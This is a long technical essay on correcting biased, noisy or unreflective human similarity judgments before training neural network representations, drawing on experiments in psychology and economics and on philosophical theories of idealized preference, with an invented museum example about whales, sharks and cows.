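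This is weaker evidence for keeping context than it seems. The people in this dataset saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, rather than picking an odd one out. The team turned each answer into triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with one that the person had passed over. The "context" was therefore the picture people were trying to match, so it is unsurprising that ignoring it hurt.

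A reasonable test for whether to remove a context effect from people's judgments is whether the context will still be there when someone uses the network. If a user searches for animals like a deer, the deer is part of the query, and a network that takes it into account will give better answers. But no future user will have seen the picture that a judge happened to see a moment earlier, so by this test its effect should be removed. Born and colleagues mention methods from 2010 and 2011 for removing such carry-over effects.

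Researchers can also choose the context themselves. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), people picked the odd one out by a named visual aspect, and judged overall similarity in a separate condition. A network can then learn each kind of similarity without mixing them. *Conditional Similarity Networks* (2016) describes an early version, a network that switches different dimensions on and off for each of four kinds of similarity. It made fewer errors than either a network with one space for all four kinds or a set of four specialist networks.

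### Modeling the judges

Some biases belong to particular judges, and a team can only correct for them if it records who gave each answer. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, did this for 638,180 odd-one-out judgments of 4,921 faces by 1,645 people. They trained a network in which everyone shares the same dimensions but each judge weights them differently. For judge $a$, the similarity of faces $i$ and $j$ is

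$$S_a(i,j) = \sum_d m_{ad}^2\, x_{id}\, x_{jd}$$

Here $x_{id}$ is how strongly face $i$ shows dimension $d$, such as old age, and $m_{ad}$ is how much the judge relies on that dimension, from 0 to 1. A judge with a weight of 0.5 on smiling counts a shared smile a quarter as much as a judge with a weight of 1.

The weights capture differences between people. When the researchers randomly swapped judges, so the model often used the wrong person's weights, its accuracy on new faces fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. A simple classifier could also use the weights to tell apart judges of different nationality or ancestry. Given one judge from each of two groups, it correctly identified which was which 86% to 88% of the time.

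A team could use such a model to balance its panel. Suppose 80 judges come from one country and 20 from another, and one pair gets 60% of the choices in the larger group and 20% in the smaller. The raw share is 52%, but it drops to 40% if the two countries count equally. The judges in this dataset were demographically unbalanced, and Andrews and colleagues recommend more diverse groups. Equal weighting doesn't make either group right, and the team would still have to explain why it chose that weighting.

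Correction could also remove a dimension that judges should not have used. Andrews and colleagues told people to ignore facial expression, so using it was an error, but two of the 22 dimensions in a version of the model without individual weights were smiling and neutral expressions.

The researchers did not try deleting these dimensions, and doing so might not work well. People describing faces that scored high on a dimension for wide faces often mentioned facial expression, perhaps because a smile widens the face. Their descriptions of the smiling dimension often mentioned skin color. Eight of the 22 dimensions also correlated above 0.9 with another dimension. Deleting the smiling dimension could therefore remove information about skin color while leaving some information about smiles.

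Modeling the judges shows how they differ, but it doesn't reveal errors they all share. If every judge gives smiles too much weight, smiling just looks like an important feature of faces. In this case, the error was recognizable only because the judges had been told to ignore smiles.

### Separating disagreement from wavering

People also contradict themselves, which makes it harder to know what a group thinks. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to recover each judge's primary label. This is the answer the person would give most often if they could face the same question many times without remembering it. Let $p$ be the chance that someone gives a different answer from their primary label. With two options, people contradict themselves when exactly one of two answers is different, so the share of repeated questions on which they do so is

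$$r = 2p(1-p), \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

If a share $s$ of all answers favor an option, the share of people whose primary label it is becomes

$$s^* = \frac{s-p}{1-2p}$$

In the museum example, A had a share of 60% after the correction for order. What this means depends on how often visitors contradict themselves:

| Contradictions on repeated questions | Chance of a non-primary answer | Visitors whose primary label is A |
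|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 32% | 20% | 67% |
| 48% | 40% | 100% |

If the contradiction rate is zero, 60 visitors in 100 always choose A and 40 always choose B. If it is 48%, all 100 lean toward A but each chooses it only 60% of the time.

The corrected share can be a poor training target because training on a share of 100% would push A and B apart without limit, even though every visitor found the choice difficult. Gordon and colleagues designed the method to test classifiers that must make a single decision, such as whether an online comment is toxic. They found a classifier that always predicts the majority's label would score only 0.73 against individual primary labels, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The usual scoring method had given scores of up to 0.95 on this task.

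The correction also increases the majority answer's share, even when that answer is wrong. If there are three options and people have a 10% chance of giving an answer other than their primary one, the whale triplet's shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 65%, 29% and 6%. If pairing the whale with the shark is an error, removing the noise makes that error look more certain.

The method assumes that non-primary answers are spread equally across all the other options. When they aren't, the formula can produce a negative share, which Gordon and colleagues replace with zero. Estimating $p$ is also difficult, because few datasets contain enough repeated questions. For one large collection of toxicity ratings, the team estimated $p$ at 12% from repeated questions. A method that predicts each judge's answers from those of similar judges gave 16% or 22%, depending on which data they used to measure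 its errors.

### Keeping only the answers people agree on

A simpler way to deal with disagreement is to drop the triplets people disagree on. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) selected the NIGHTS triplets this way because they wanted instinctive judgments that everyone shares. They began with 100,000 triplets and collected votes in ten rounds, dropping a triplet once its votes were no longer unanimous. They kept the 20,019 triplets that had at least six votes, all for the same picture. They also discarded every answer from the roughly 20% of participants who failed a check in which one option was the reference picture and the other was unrelated.

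Filtering by agreement removes noise effectively. If people have no preference, six independent votes all agree only about 3% of the time. If 60% of people prefer one picture, the votes all agree about 5% of the time. But if 95% of people share a misconception, all six votes agree on it 74% of the time, and the dataset then records it as unanimous. The filter therefore keeps widespread biases and drops most triplets on which people are almost evenly split, including those on which a slim majority is right.

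Fu and colleagues checked the similarity judgments they collected with a different task, in which people saw pictures for half a second each and said whether two of them were the same. Existing similarity measures that agreed with people on one task also tended to agree with them on the other. So the answers probably don't depend much on how the question was asked, but a bias in people's first impressions would affect both tasks.

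Gordon and colleagues object to filtering because it removes the hardest cases and hides opinions that the system's users still hold. Filtering similarity judgments also discards information a network could learn, because a close call shows that two pictures are about equally similar to the reference.

Zandberg and colleagues treated a zebra finch's choices as clear if it picked the same side more than 70% of the time for a given sound, and as ambiguous if it did so 50% to 70% of the time. This gave them 2,099 clear triplets and 1,073 ambiguous ones. For a clear triplet, training pushed the rejected sound farther from the new sound than the chosen sound was, by at least a set margin. For an ambiguous triplet, it pushed the two distances toward being equal.

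The network trained on both clear and ambiguous triplets predicted the birds' choices best. It outperformed a similar network trained only on clear triplets, even though the test used only clear choices, so the ambiguous triplets had improved the representation more generally. But equal distances are a crude target, because they treat a 50–50 split and a 70–30 split alike, a difference that a soft target would keep.

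Chance or a preference for one perch could also make a triplet pass the filter. A triplet could count as clear after only two choices, and two random choices match half the time. A bird that strongly preferred one perch would look even more consistent. The team reduced this problem by excluding birds that were less than 65% accurate on sounds they had already learned, but matching choices still don't show whether a bird was responding to the sound or favoring a perch.

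### Removing a direction from the representation

If a team discovers a bias after fitting the representation, it can try to remove it there. This works only for biases that concern a feature of the items, such as body outline, and not for effects of order. The museum would label each animal as fish-shaped or not, then find the direction in the representation along which the two groups differ. If $u$ is that direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, the museum can subtract it from each representation $x$:

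$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

Items then no longer differ along $u$. But suppose the network recognizes sea animals by another direction $v$, also of length 1, and the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is 0.6. The part of $v$ that survives is $v - 0.6u$, and its squared length is

$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

The museum has removed 36% of the squared length of a direction it needs, because being fish-shaped and living in the sea overlap.

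In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found the exact way to remove a label with the smallest average change to the representation. They proved that, for all convex losses (including the usual ones), linear classifiers can learn nothing about the label if and only if every group has the same average representation. LEACE makes these averages equal by rescaling the data so that they vary equally in every direction, removing the unwanted direction, and then reversing the scaling. The 36% calculation therefore applies in the rescaled space, where the cosine is the correlation between two features.

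LEACE is appropriate only if the feature should have no influence at all. If people merely gave outline too much weight, the museum should reduce outline's influence instead of removing it. The museum could subtract only part of the direction, but it would then need to know how large the bias is, which it can't learn from the judgments.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between how often the classifier recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the team retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, so a correction can look much better before a new system is trained on it.

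Erasing a feature reduces performance much more when the feature is closely related to the task. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased information about whether a chest tube was present from representations of X-rays, then tried to detect collapsed lungs. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE forces every linear score to have the same average in both groups, but an accurate score for collapsed lungs has to be higher on average for X-rays with a tube. A linear classifier's performance fell from 0.907 to 0.731, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

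He and colleagues recovered most of this loss by equalizing the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, which raised the score to 0.865. The museum could likewise erase outline separately among sea animals and land animals, which would preserve the difference between the two groups. On photographs of celebrities, where most pairs of features were only weakly related, this version had little advantage over ordinary LEACE.

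Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased information. In the celebrity photographs, a linear classifier tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, which the method guarantees. On new photographs, nonlinear classifiers recovered the erased features with average scores of 0.863 to 0.903. A team should therefore test for leftover information with nonlinear classifiers on new data.

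Newer methods also target nonlinear information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports tests on biographies in which three kinds of classifier predicted gender at most 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting professions was between 73.3% and 75.4%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a feature becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information. Success against a few kinds of classifier doesn't refute the conjecture by Belrose and colleagues that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

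Equal averages also don't guarantee that outline no longer affects similarity, because similarity depends on distances. Suppose that, on one dimension, half of the fish-shaped animals are at −1 and half are at +1, while all other animals are at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet the other animals are all at the same point, and every fish-shaped animal is 1 away from them. The museum should therefore check the distances directly, for example by testing whether animals that are otherwise equally similar are still closer together when they share an outline.

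## Eliciting the judgments people would endorse on reflection

So far, researchers or zoologists have decided which of the visitors' answers were mistaken. The museum could instead let the visitors decide. It would then use a reflectively endorsed target, which consists of the answers visitors keep or adopt after learning more and seeing where their own answers conflict.

Philosophers have long debated similar proposals about what people want. Their objections also apply to similarity judgments, although some are much stronger for judgments about melodies than for judgments about whales.

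### Theories of idealized preference

People often want things only because they are misinformed, like a thirsty hiker who wants to drink from a polluted stream. Full-information accounts therefore tie what is good for people to what they would want if they were fully informed. In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) held that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. The two versions may need different things, since a fully informed hiker would have no use for a map but would still want the actual hiker to carry one.

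Other philosophers start from consistency. Nelson Goodman (1955) argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. John Rawls (1971) applied this method to justice and called its end point reflective equilibrium. People reach it by revising their principles or their considered judgments about particular cases, whichever seem less secure, until the two agree.

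The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) extended idealization to all of humanity. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they were better informed, more rational and more united. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on it only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

Each theory replaces actual preferences with idealized ones. A reflectively endorsed target likewise replaces people's first impressions of similarity with the judgments they would endorse on reflection. If the museum followed Brandt or Railton, it would count an answer as an error when the visitor would drop it after learning the relevant facts. If it followed Rawls, it would let visitors compare their answers with a general rule and revise either the answers or the rule. If it followed Yudkowsky, it would use only the answers that informed visitors agree on.

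Kazeev and Phan object that Yudkowsky's proposal still uses what people would want as its standard, so developers would have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation to apply it. The museum has a more manageable task because it can teach real visitors and ask them again.

### Why idealize at all?

Some philosophers think that our attitudes make things good. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why they should then care about improved attitudes instead of the ones we have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

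1. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better.
2. In the same way, it would make sense to improve people's attitudes if they tracked an independent fact about what is good.
3. But according to the theories he criticizes, there is no such independent fact. Something is good because people would want it under the right conditions.
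4. So these theories can't justify idealizing in the natural way, and they need some other reason for it.

If a watch made it noon by pointing to twelve, a flat battery would be no reason to distrust it.

The philosopher David Sobel replied, in effect, that people want things for what they take them to be like. The hiker wants clean water, so learning about the pollution shows that the stream isn't what the hiker wants, and this requires no independent fact about what is good. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Another reply compares value to color. Even if being red just means looking red to people, it seems reasonable to specify that they have normal eyesight and are looking in daylight.

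For species and diagnoses, Enoch's challenge has an easy answer. When lineages split doesn't depend on what visitors think, so teaching visitors about lungs and milk makes their judgments more accurate, just as checking the battery helps ensure that a watch is right. But the visitors are then less necessary, because the museum could consult an evolutionary tree directly. Their reflection adds something only on questions the tree can't settle, such as how much ancestry should count compared with habitat.

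Whether two faces or two melodies are similar may depend only on how they strike people. Suppose someone learns that two strangers are sisters and then finds their faces more alike. She may have noticed a resemblance she had missed, or the news may have changed what she counts as a resemblance. If first impressions determine how similar faces are, her second judgment is no better than her first.

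Sobel's reply suggests that a second look or listen is a genuine correction when someone saw a face in poor light or heard a melody over traffic, because they were not responding to the face or melody itself. Telling judges who the sisters' parents are is different, because it adds no information about how the faces look. A team that gives judges such information needs a purpose that justifies it, such as tracing family relationships.

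### Is there a single informed viewpoint?

Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) had earlier raised a different problem for full-information accounts. To compare two lives fairly, an informed judge has to know what it is like to live each one. But some experiences are available only to people who have not had certain other experiences. Someone who has lived in a big city can't fully know what village life is like for a person who has never left. So no single viewpoint can contain all the information. Rosati adds that what people can appreciate depends on their character and abilities. A version of someone that could appreciate everything might be so different that the actual person would have no reason to accept its judgments.

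One reply is that the judge could live the lives in turn, forgetting each before starting the next. But she would then have to compare lives she no longer remembers. If she recovered all the memories at once, she would lose the innocence that some of the lives depended on. It may be better to require only the information that bears on the choice.

That reply works well for animals and diagnoses, where new knowledge adds a way of comparing items without removing the old one. A visitor who learns that whales are mammals can still see that a whale is shaped like a shark, and a doctor who reads a biopsy report can still see that two moles look identical.

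Reflective judgments are harder to elicit for melodies, because musicians who have learned to hear chord structure may no longer be able to hear a tune as a beginner does, and each kind of listener may notice similarities that the other misses. Answers collected after listeners are trained may therefore not show what they "really" thought before. It would be safer to treat trained and untrained listeners as two groups of judges and choose between them according to who will use the network.

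### Different procedures, different answers

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the view that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value. One problem is indeterminacy, because different ways of idealizing the same person may lead to different values. Procedures can differ in which facts the person learns, in what order, for how long and in whose company. The view is also circular, because the person would have to rely on values to pick the right procedure, but the procedure was supposed to determine which values the person should have.

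Carlsmith also worries about passivity, because people partly create who they become rather than simply discovering it. He still accepts the modest claims that people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give the results of different procedures.

The same difficulty arises in the museum. A visitor who reads mostly about ancestry may end up pairing the whale with the cow, while one who reads mostly about ocean life may keep pairing it with the shark.

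A practical response, borrowed from Yudkowsky, is to run several reasonable procedures, correct only the triplets on which they agree, and leave the others with their raw shares. Another procedure might still disagree, and many triplets might go uncorrected, but this approach lets a team measure the indeterminacy.

### A revision procedure for triplets

To show people their inconsistencies, a team first has to find them. Suppose a visitor says that a bat is more like a sparrow than a mouse, because bats and sparrows fly. She says that a sparrow is more like a mouse than a bat, because sparrows and mice eat grain around barns. Finally, she says that a mouse is more like a bat than a sparrow, because mice and bats are mammals. If $d$ is the distance between two animals, her answers require

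$$d(\text{bat, sparrow}) < d(\text{bat, mouse}) < d(\text{mouse, sparrow}) < d(\text{bat, sparrow})$$

The same distance appears at both ends, so no set of distances can satisfy all three answers. Yet she had a sensible reason for each of them. A revision procedure should therefore let people explain a conflict as well as remove it. The museum could proceed in five steps:

1. Visitors judge about 30 triplets and say how sure they are of each answer. Some triplets repeat the same three animals with a different reference animal, so that conflicts can show up.
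2. Visitors read short cards with facts that the museum's written standard treats as relevant. A card may say that whales nurse their young, but not that whales belong with cows.
3. The museum shows visitors a few sets of their own answers that conflict, with a neutral explanation of why.
4. Visitors can change an answer, keep it, say that they were comparing the animals in different respects, or say that they can't decide. The museum preselects none of these options.
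5. A week or two later, visitors judge the same triplets again without seeing their earlier answers.

The delay shows whether a change lasts. The museum also needs a control group that judges the triplets at the same times but reads something unrelated and sees no conflicts. Some visitors would change their answers without any reflection, as some THINGS workers did when they saw a triplet twice.

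Suppose each group has 100 visitors, and both start with the familiar shares for the whale triplet:

| | Whale–shark | Whale–cow | Shark–cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, both groups | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After the procedure and a delay | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Control group after the same delay | 58% | 32% | 10% |

In this invented example, the procedure raises the whale–cow share by 24 percentage points compared with the control group, with a standard error of about 7 points. In a network that fits the revised shares, the whale–cow similarity would exceed the whale–shark similarity by $\ln(56/36)$, or about 0.44. The answers of the 36 visitors who still choose the shark remain in the target. If a short quiz confirms that these visitors know whales are mammals, ignorance of that fact no longer explains their choice.

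### Do people correct themselves?

Economists have tested parts of this procedure with gambles. If two gambles each use tickets numbered 1 to 100 and pay the same prize on tickets 26 to 100, only the other 25 tickets can make a difference, so changing the shared prize should not change which gamble a person prefers. This is the sure-thing principle. Leonard Savage made it part of his theory of rational choice, but broke it in 1952 when the economist Maurice Allais gave him such choices. After thinking it over, Savage changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) analyzes the reasoning behind this change.

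Most people are harder to persuade. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) asked 29 people to make similar choices, gave them arguments for the opposite behavior, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle.

Their choices were hypothetical, but other researchers later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them followed it after reading an argument in its favor. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading an argument against it. In the end, 61 people broke it, only one more than at first.

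So if the museum presented only the case for ancestry, many visitors would probably shift their judgments toward the cow, and the museum could easily mistake that shift for the result of reflection.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) avoided arguing for either side. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One was transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule. Participants then chose between gambles themselves, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted beside their choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

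Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left 37% unresolved. For transitivity, the rule most like the one in the bat example, they changed their choices in 66% of 41 conflicts and dropped the rule in only 5%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret such changes as evidence that the original choices were often mistakes.

Participants might instead have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed rules, such as one that requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Only about 10% of participants accepted each reversed rule. When these participants resolved a conflict between the rule and their choices, they dropped the rule 64% of the time instead of changing their choices.

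An online version with 500 participants was less reassuring. It tested independence, a rule closely related to the sure-thing principle. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse equally often. Fewer people had accepted the reversed rule, and those people tended to understand the instructions less well. Still, changing an answer to fit a rule does not always show insight. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who scored above average did both about equally often.

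### When people break a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, modified this experiment and reached a different conclusion. They left out the reversed rules, which may have made the ordinary ones look more attractive. They let participants review all the choices related to a rule, including those that did not break it. They also used gambles in which people might have a reason to break a rule, such as this pair:

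| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for Gamble 2. One of the rules therefore requires everyone to choose Gamble 1. But someone who chooses it may end up in the last column with nothing, knowing that Gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret could deliberately choose Gamble 2.

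The team called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected it and accepted the rule, and intentional if the person kept it and rejected the rule. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. The team could clearly classify about half of the participants, and 52% of those intentionally broke at least one rule.

The two teams used different gambles and partly different rules, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Even so, the conflicting results make Carlsmith's worry more concrete. The number of answers that count as errors can depend on how researchers run the revision.

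The museum can adopt precautions from both experiments by letting visitors review all their answers, not only those that conflict, and by showing a separate group a meaningless rule to see how many people change their answers anyway. It should also keep sessions short. In a version where Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants $1 for rejecting a rule, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of these conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

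The gambles paid money, so participants had a reason to care about their final choice. A museum visitor gains nothing by deciding carefully where a whale belongs in a triplet, so visitors might leave more conflicts unresolved or accept whatever answer the museum seems to prefer.

### Which disagreements does discussion resolve?

Visitors could also discuss their answers with each other. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied this with 316 online workers. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated a particular relation between a person and a place, such as that the person had lived there. The team put workers into groups of three in which one disagreed with the other two. The group members exchanged written arguments in two rounds, and then each privately chose an answer or marked the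 case as irresolvable.

The team analyzed 308 groups, including 102 that had lost a member, leaving one person on each side. It counted a case as resolved only if everyone chose the same answer. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the team's statistical model, the odds of agreement when all members blamed personal taste were about a ninth of the odds when none did. The same ratio was a little under a quarter for vague definitions and for contradictory evidence.

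This suggests that discussion would help more with whales than with melodies, since visitors who disagree about a whale may lack a fact. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may conclude that the question is a matter of taste. After controlling for the reasons, groups were also no less likely to agree about sarcasm than about the relations, even though the relations had an official definition.

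Not every agreement should count as a success. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers a 50-cent bonus when the whole group gave the correct answer, so a worker who held out alone could cost everyone money. Groups also agreed more often when some members wrote much more than others. The members who wrote more may have had better arguments, or the others may have given in.

The museum can reduce this pressure by collecting final answers privately, as this team did, and by paying visitors the same whether or not they agree. It should also have several groups discuss the same triplet, because if half the groups settle on the shark and half on the cow, the outcome depends on who took part in the discussion.

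Discussion is also the wrong way to resolve some disagreements. Chen and Zhang (2023) designed a process that measures ambiguity and disagreement separately. People discuss the cases with more disagreement and write new guidelines, while ambiguous cases are given more context. For example, visitors who can't tell whether a blurred photograph shows a dolphin or a shark need a better photograph, whereas discussion could help visitors who all see a dolphin but disagree about what dolphins resemble.

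### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Reflecting on every triplet would take too long. The 4.7 million answers in THINGS took about 3,900 hours at three seconds each, and would have taken almost 400,000 hours at five minutes each. A team would have to collect careful judgments for a small sample and predict the rest.

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried something similar with about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Participants gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements compared quantities, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were claims by politicians and journalists, which participants could research online. For the quantities, participants had 15 seconds to give a fast answer, another minute to revise it, and three more minutes to reach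 a slow answer. For the political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

The team measured a model's error as the average squared difference between its prediction and a person's slow answer. On the quantity questions, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. A regression that pooled people's answers to each question reduced this to 0.098. When the team hid about 97% of the slow answers during training, the error was 0.114, so about 60% of the improvement remained. On the political claims, the best result was 0.123, only slightly better than the 0.137 from always predicting 50%.

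Evans and colleagues consider their dataset a poor test of the idea. Fast and slow answers were too similar, and the team could not distinguish stable differences between people from noise. The regression also did not use the questions' content, so it could not predict answers to new questions. Language models did not help, but they were far weaker in 2018 than they are now.

People often remained unsure or wrong after several minutes of thought, so their slow judgments differ from correct ones. A model that predicted everyone would give the true answer with certainty had an error of 0.216 on the quantity questions, which was worse than always predicting 50%. A network trained to predict endorsed judgments would also have to reproduce people's doubts and errors.

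Evans and colleagues recommend using tasks that reward longer thought, collecting more answers per person, and asking questions about something other than facts. Similarity judgments could meet the last condition. But in these experiments on gambles, discussion and slow judgments, no team asked people to revise similarity judgments or trained a representation on revised answers.

### Testing for order effects and rationalization

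If the order in which people learn facts changes their final answers, there is no single endorsed target. The museum can check for this by giving half of the visitors the cards about ancestry first and the other half the cards about habitat first. Suppose 66% of the ancestry-first visitors choose whale–cow, compared with 46% of the habitat-first visitors. Reporting only the 56% average would leave out this 20-point difference. With 50 visitors in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the museum should repeat the test with more people before drawing a conclusion.

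If the difference persists, averaging the results from the two orders would balance the effect of order but wouldn't show which answer visitors endorse. The museum could report both sets of shares or leave the triplet uncorrected. Careful thought probably won't remove the difference, since reflection did not stop order from affecting how philosophers rated trolley problems.

People may also defend an answer because they have already given it. Asking for reasons could make this worse, since someone who clicked on the shark without much thought may invent an argument for it and then be convinced by it. To test for this, the museum can have another group read the cards before judging any triplets. If 70% of this group choose whale–cow, but only 56% of the visitors who judged first end up choosing it, some of those visitors may be defending their original answers.

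People can also rationalize changing their answers to fit the rule. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants struggled most with the choices that broke the rule, and eventually changed them all to fit it. This person may have discovered a real preference, or may have welcomed a way to settle difficult choices. The confidence ratings from the first step can help distinguish these explanations. If most of the changes come from visitors who were initially unsure, the rule may only be breaking ties, and a soft target that stays close to 50–50 would represent their views better than their final answers.

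## Training on corrected judgments and testing whether the gains survive

A museum that has consulted zoologists, removed a bias or asked visitors to revise their answers will have at most a few thousand corrected judgments, and perhaps fifty times as many raw ones. It has to train a network on both, then check whether the network generalizes as well as one trained only on the raw judgments.

### Combining a few corrections with many raw judgments

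Suppose the museum has 100,000 raw triplets, and its zoologists have corrected 2,000 of them. The museum could discard the raw answers and train only on the corrected ones. This removes the visitors' mistakes, but the network learns nothing about chairs or cups, and it can easily overfit so few answers.

A small set of human judgments can be inadequate for training a network. Ørting, Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Feature learning based on visual similarity triplets in medical image analysis*, studied emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue, and wanted to train networks on similarity judgments of lung scans. They had earlier found that triplets from online workers could predict the type of emphysema better than chance, but in preliminary tests these triplets were too few or too noisy to train a network. They instead simulated triplets from experts' severity scores. On new scans,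 the best network still got 39% of triplets wrong, compared with 49% for an untrained network. It did much better at telling severe cases from milder ones, with 9% wrong compared with the untrained network's 29%.

Another option is to keep the raw data and override only the answers known to be wrong. This preserves what visitors know about everything else, but the uncorrected mistakes will work against the corrections. Suppose 5,000 of the raw triplets contain the same error about body outline as the whale triplet, and the zoologists corrected 2,000 of them. If the network treats all 5,000 alike, it will settle on a weighted average of the two sets of shares. With raw shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent and corrected shares of 20, 60 and 20 percent, the average is

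$$0.6 \times (60, 30, 10) + 0.4 \times (20, 60, 20) = (44, 42, 14)$$

The network still groups the whale with the shark, by 44% to 42%. The museum would do better to drop the 3,000 triplets that it suspects are wrong but can't correct.

It could also give the two kinds of judgment separate losses and choose how much each one counts:

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{raw}} + \beta\,L_{\text{corrected}} + \lambda \lVert W - \bar{w} I \rVert^2$$

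$L_{\text{raw}}$ is the average mismatch with the visitors' shares, $L_{\text{corrected}}$ is the average mismatch with the corrected shares, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The last term, the penalty from AligNet and gLocal, pulls the map $W$ toward an even scaling of the original representation. If both sets contain triplets like the whale one, the whale moves closer to the cow once $\beta$ exceeds 3/7 (about 0.43).

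With $\beta$ at 0.5, each of the 2,000 corrected triplets counts 49 times as much as each of the 98,000 others, so a zoologist's mistake in one of them carries the same extra weight. Ørting and colleagues limited the influence of bad triplets by capping the loss, so that a triplet the network gets badly wrong stops affecting it. This is sensible for careless answers, but the correction would also have no effect on a network that starts with the whale very far from the cow.

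Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a network to grade photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. They had grades from a screening program and from ophthalmologists, and trained the network to predict each as a separate output, so they didn't have to choose how much weight to give each source. The museum could similarly fit one map to visitors' judgments and another to zoologists' judgments on top of a shared network, then use whichever suits the task.

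Finally, the museum could correct a teacher network and have it label more data, as AligNet does with raw judgments. This looks like the best option when corrections are scarce, but the teacher will also spread any mistake in the correction across all the new labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that most of the benefit for learning from few examples remained when they used up to 100 times fewer triplets or images, so a museum could feasibly train several versions and compare them.

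### Why the pull toward the original network matters

Judgments of random triplets almost never depend on the difference between two dog breeds. Suppose one number in the representation captures that difference, and let $w$ be the weight the map gives it. If the judgments don't raise or lower $w$, only the penalty affects it.

The naive map penalizes large weights. Its penalty for this number is $\lambda w^2$, which is smallest when $w = 0$, so training gradually erases the difference between the breeds. The other penalty is roughly $\lambda (w - \bar{w})^2$, which is smallest when $w$ equals the average weight $\bar{w}$. At that value, the difference matters about as much as it did in the original network.

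In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, both the naive map and gLocal brought one CLIP network's agreement with people to about 60%. But the network's average accuracy with five examples per category fell from 67.7% to 47.6% with the naive map and rose to 69.9% with gLocal. The naive map seemed to discard everything except what kind of thing a picture showed, while gLocal stayed sensitive to pose, color and the number of objects. A team that fitted corrected judgments with a naive map could easily blame the correction for a loss of accuracy caused by the fitting.

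The pull toward the original network also weakens the correction. If zoologists want to separate two dolphins that the network represents as nearly identical, a large $\lambda$ will keep them together. The museum should therefore try several values of $\lambda$ and check both how well the network fits held-out corrections and how many images keep their nearest neighbors.

A linear map can also use only information that the network already has. If nothing in a representation distinguishes mammals from fish, no choice of $W$ will add that distinction. The gLocal paper suggests that this limitation is why its method did not consistently help ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

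### Four networks to compare

To find out what a correction costs, the museum needs to train four versions of the same network:

- The unaligned version uses no human judgments. If the others learn from a teacher, this one should learn from the same teacher without the human adjustment, so that it also benefits from the extra training.
- The raw version uses the visitors' answers as they gave them.
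- The corrected version uses the same triplets with the corrections.
- The sham version uses the same triplets with an equal number of random changes of about the same size.

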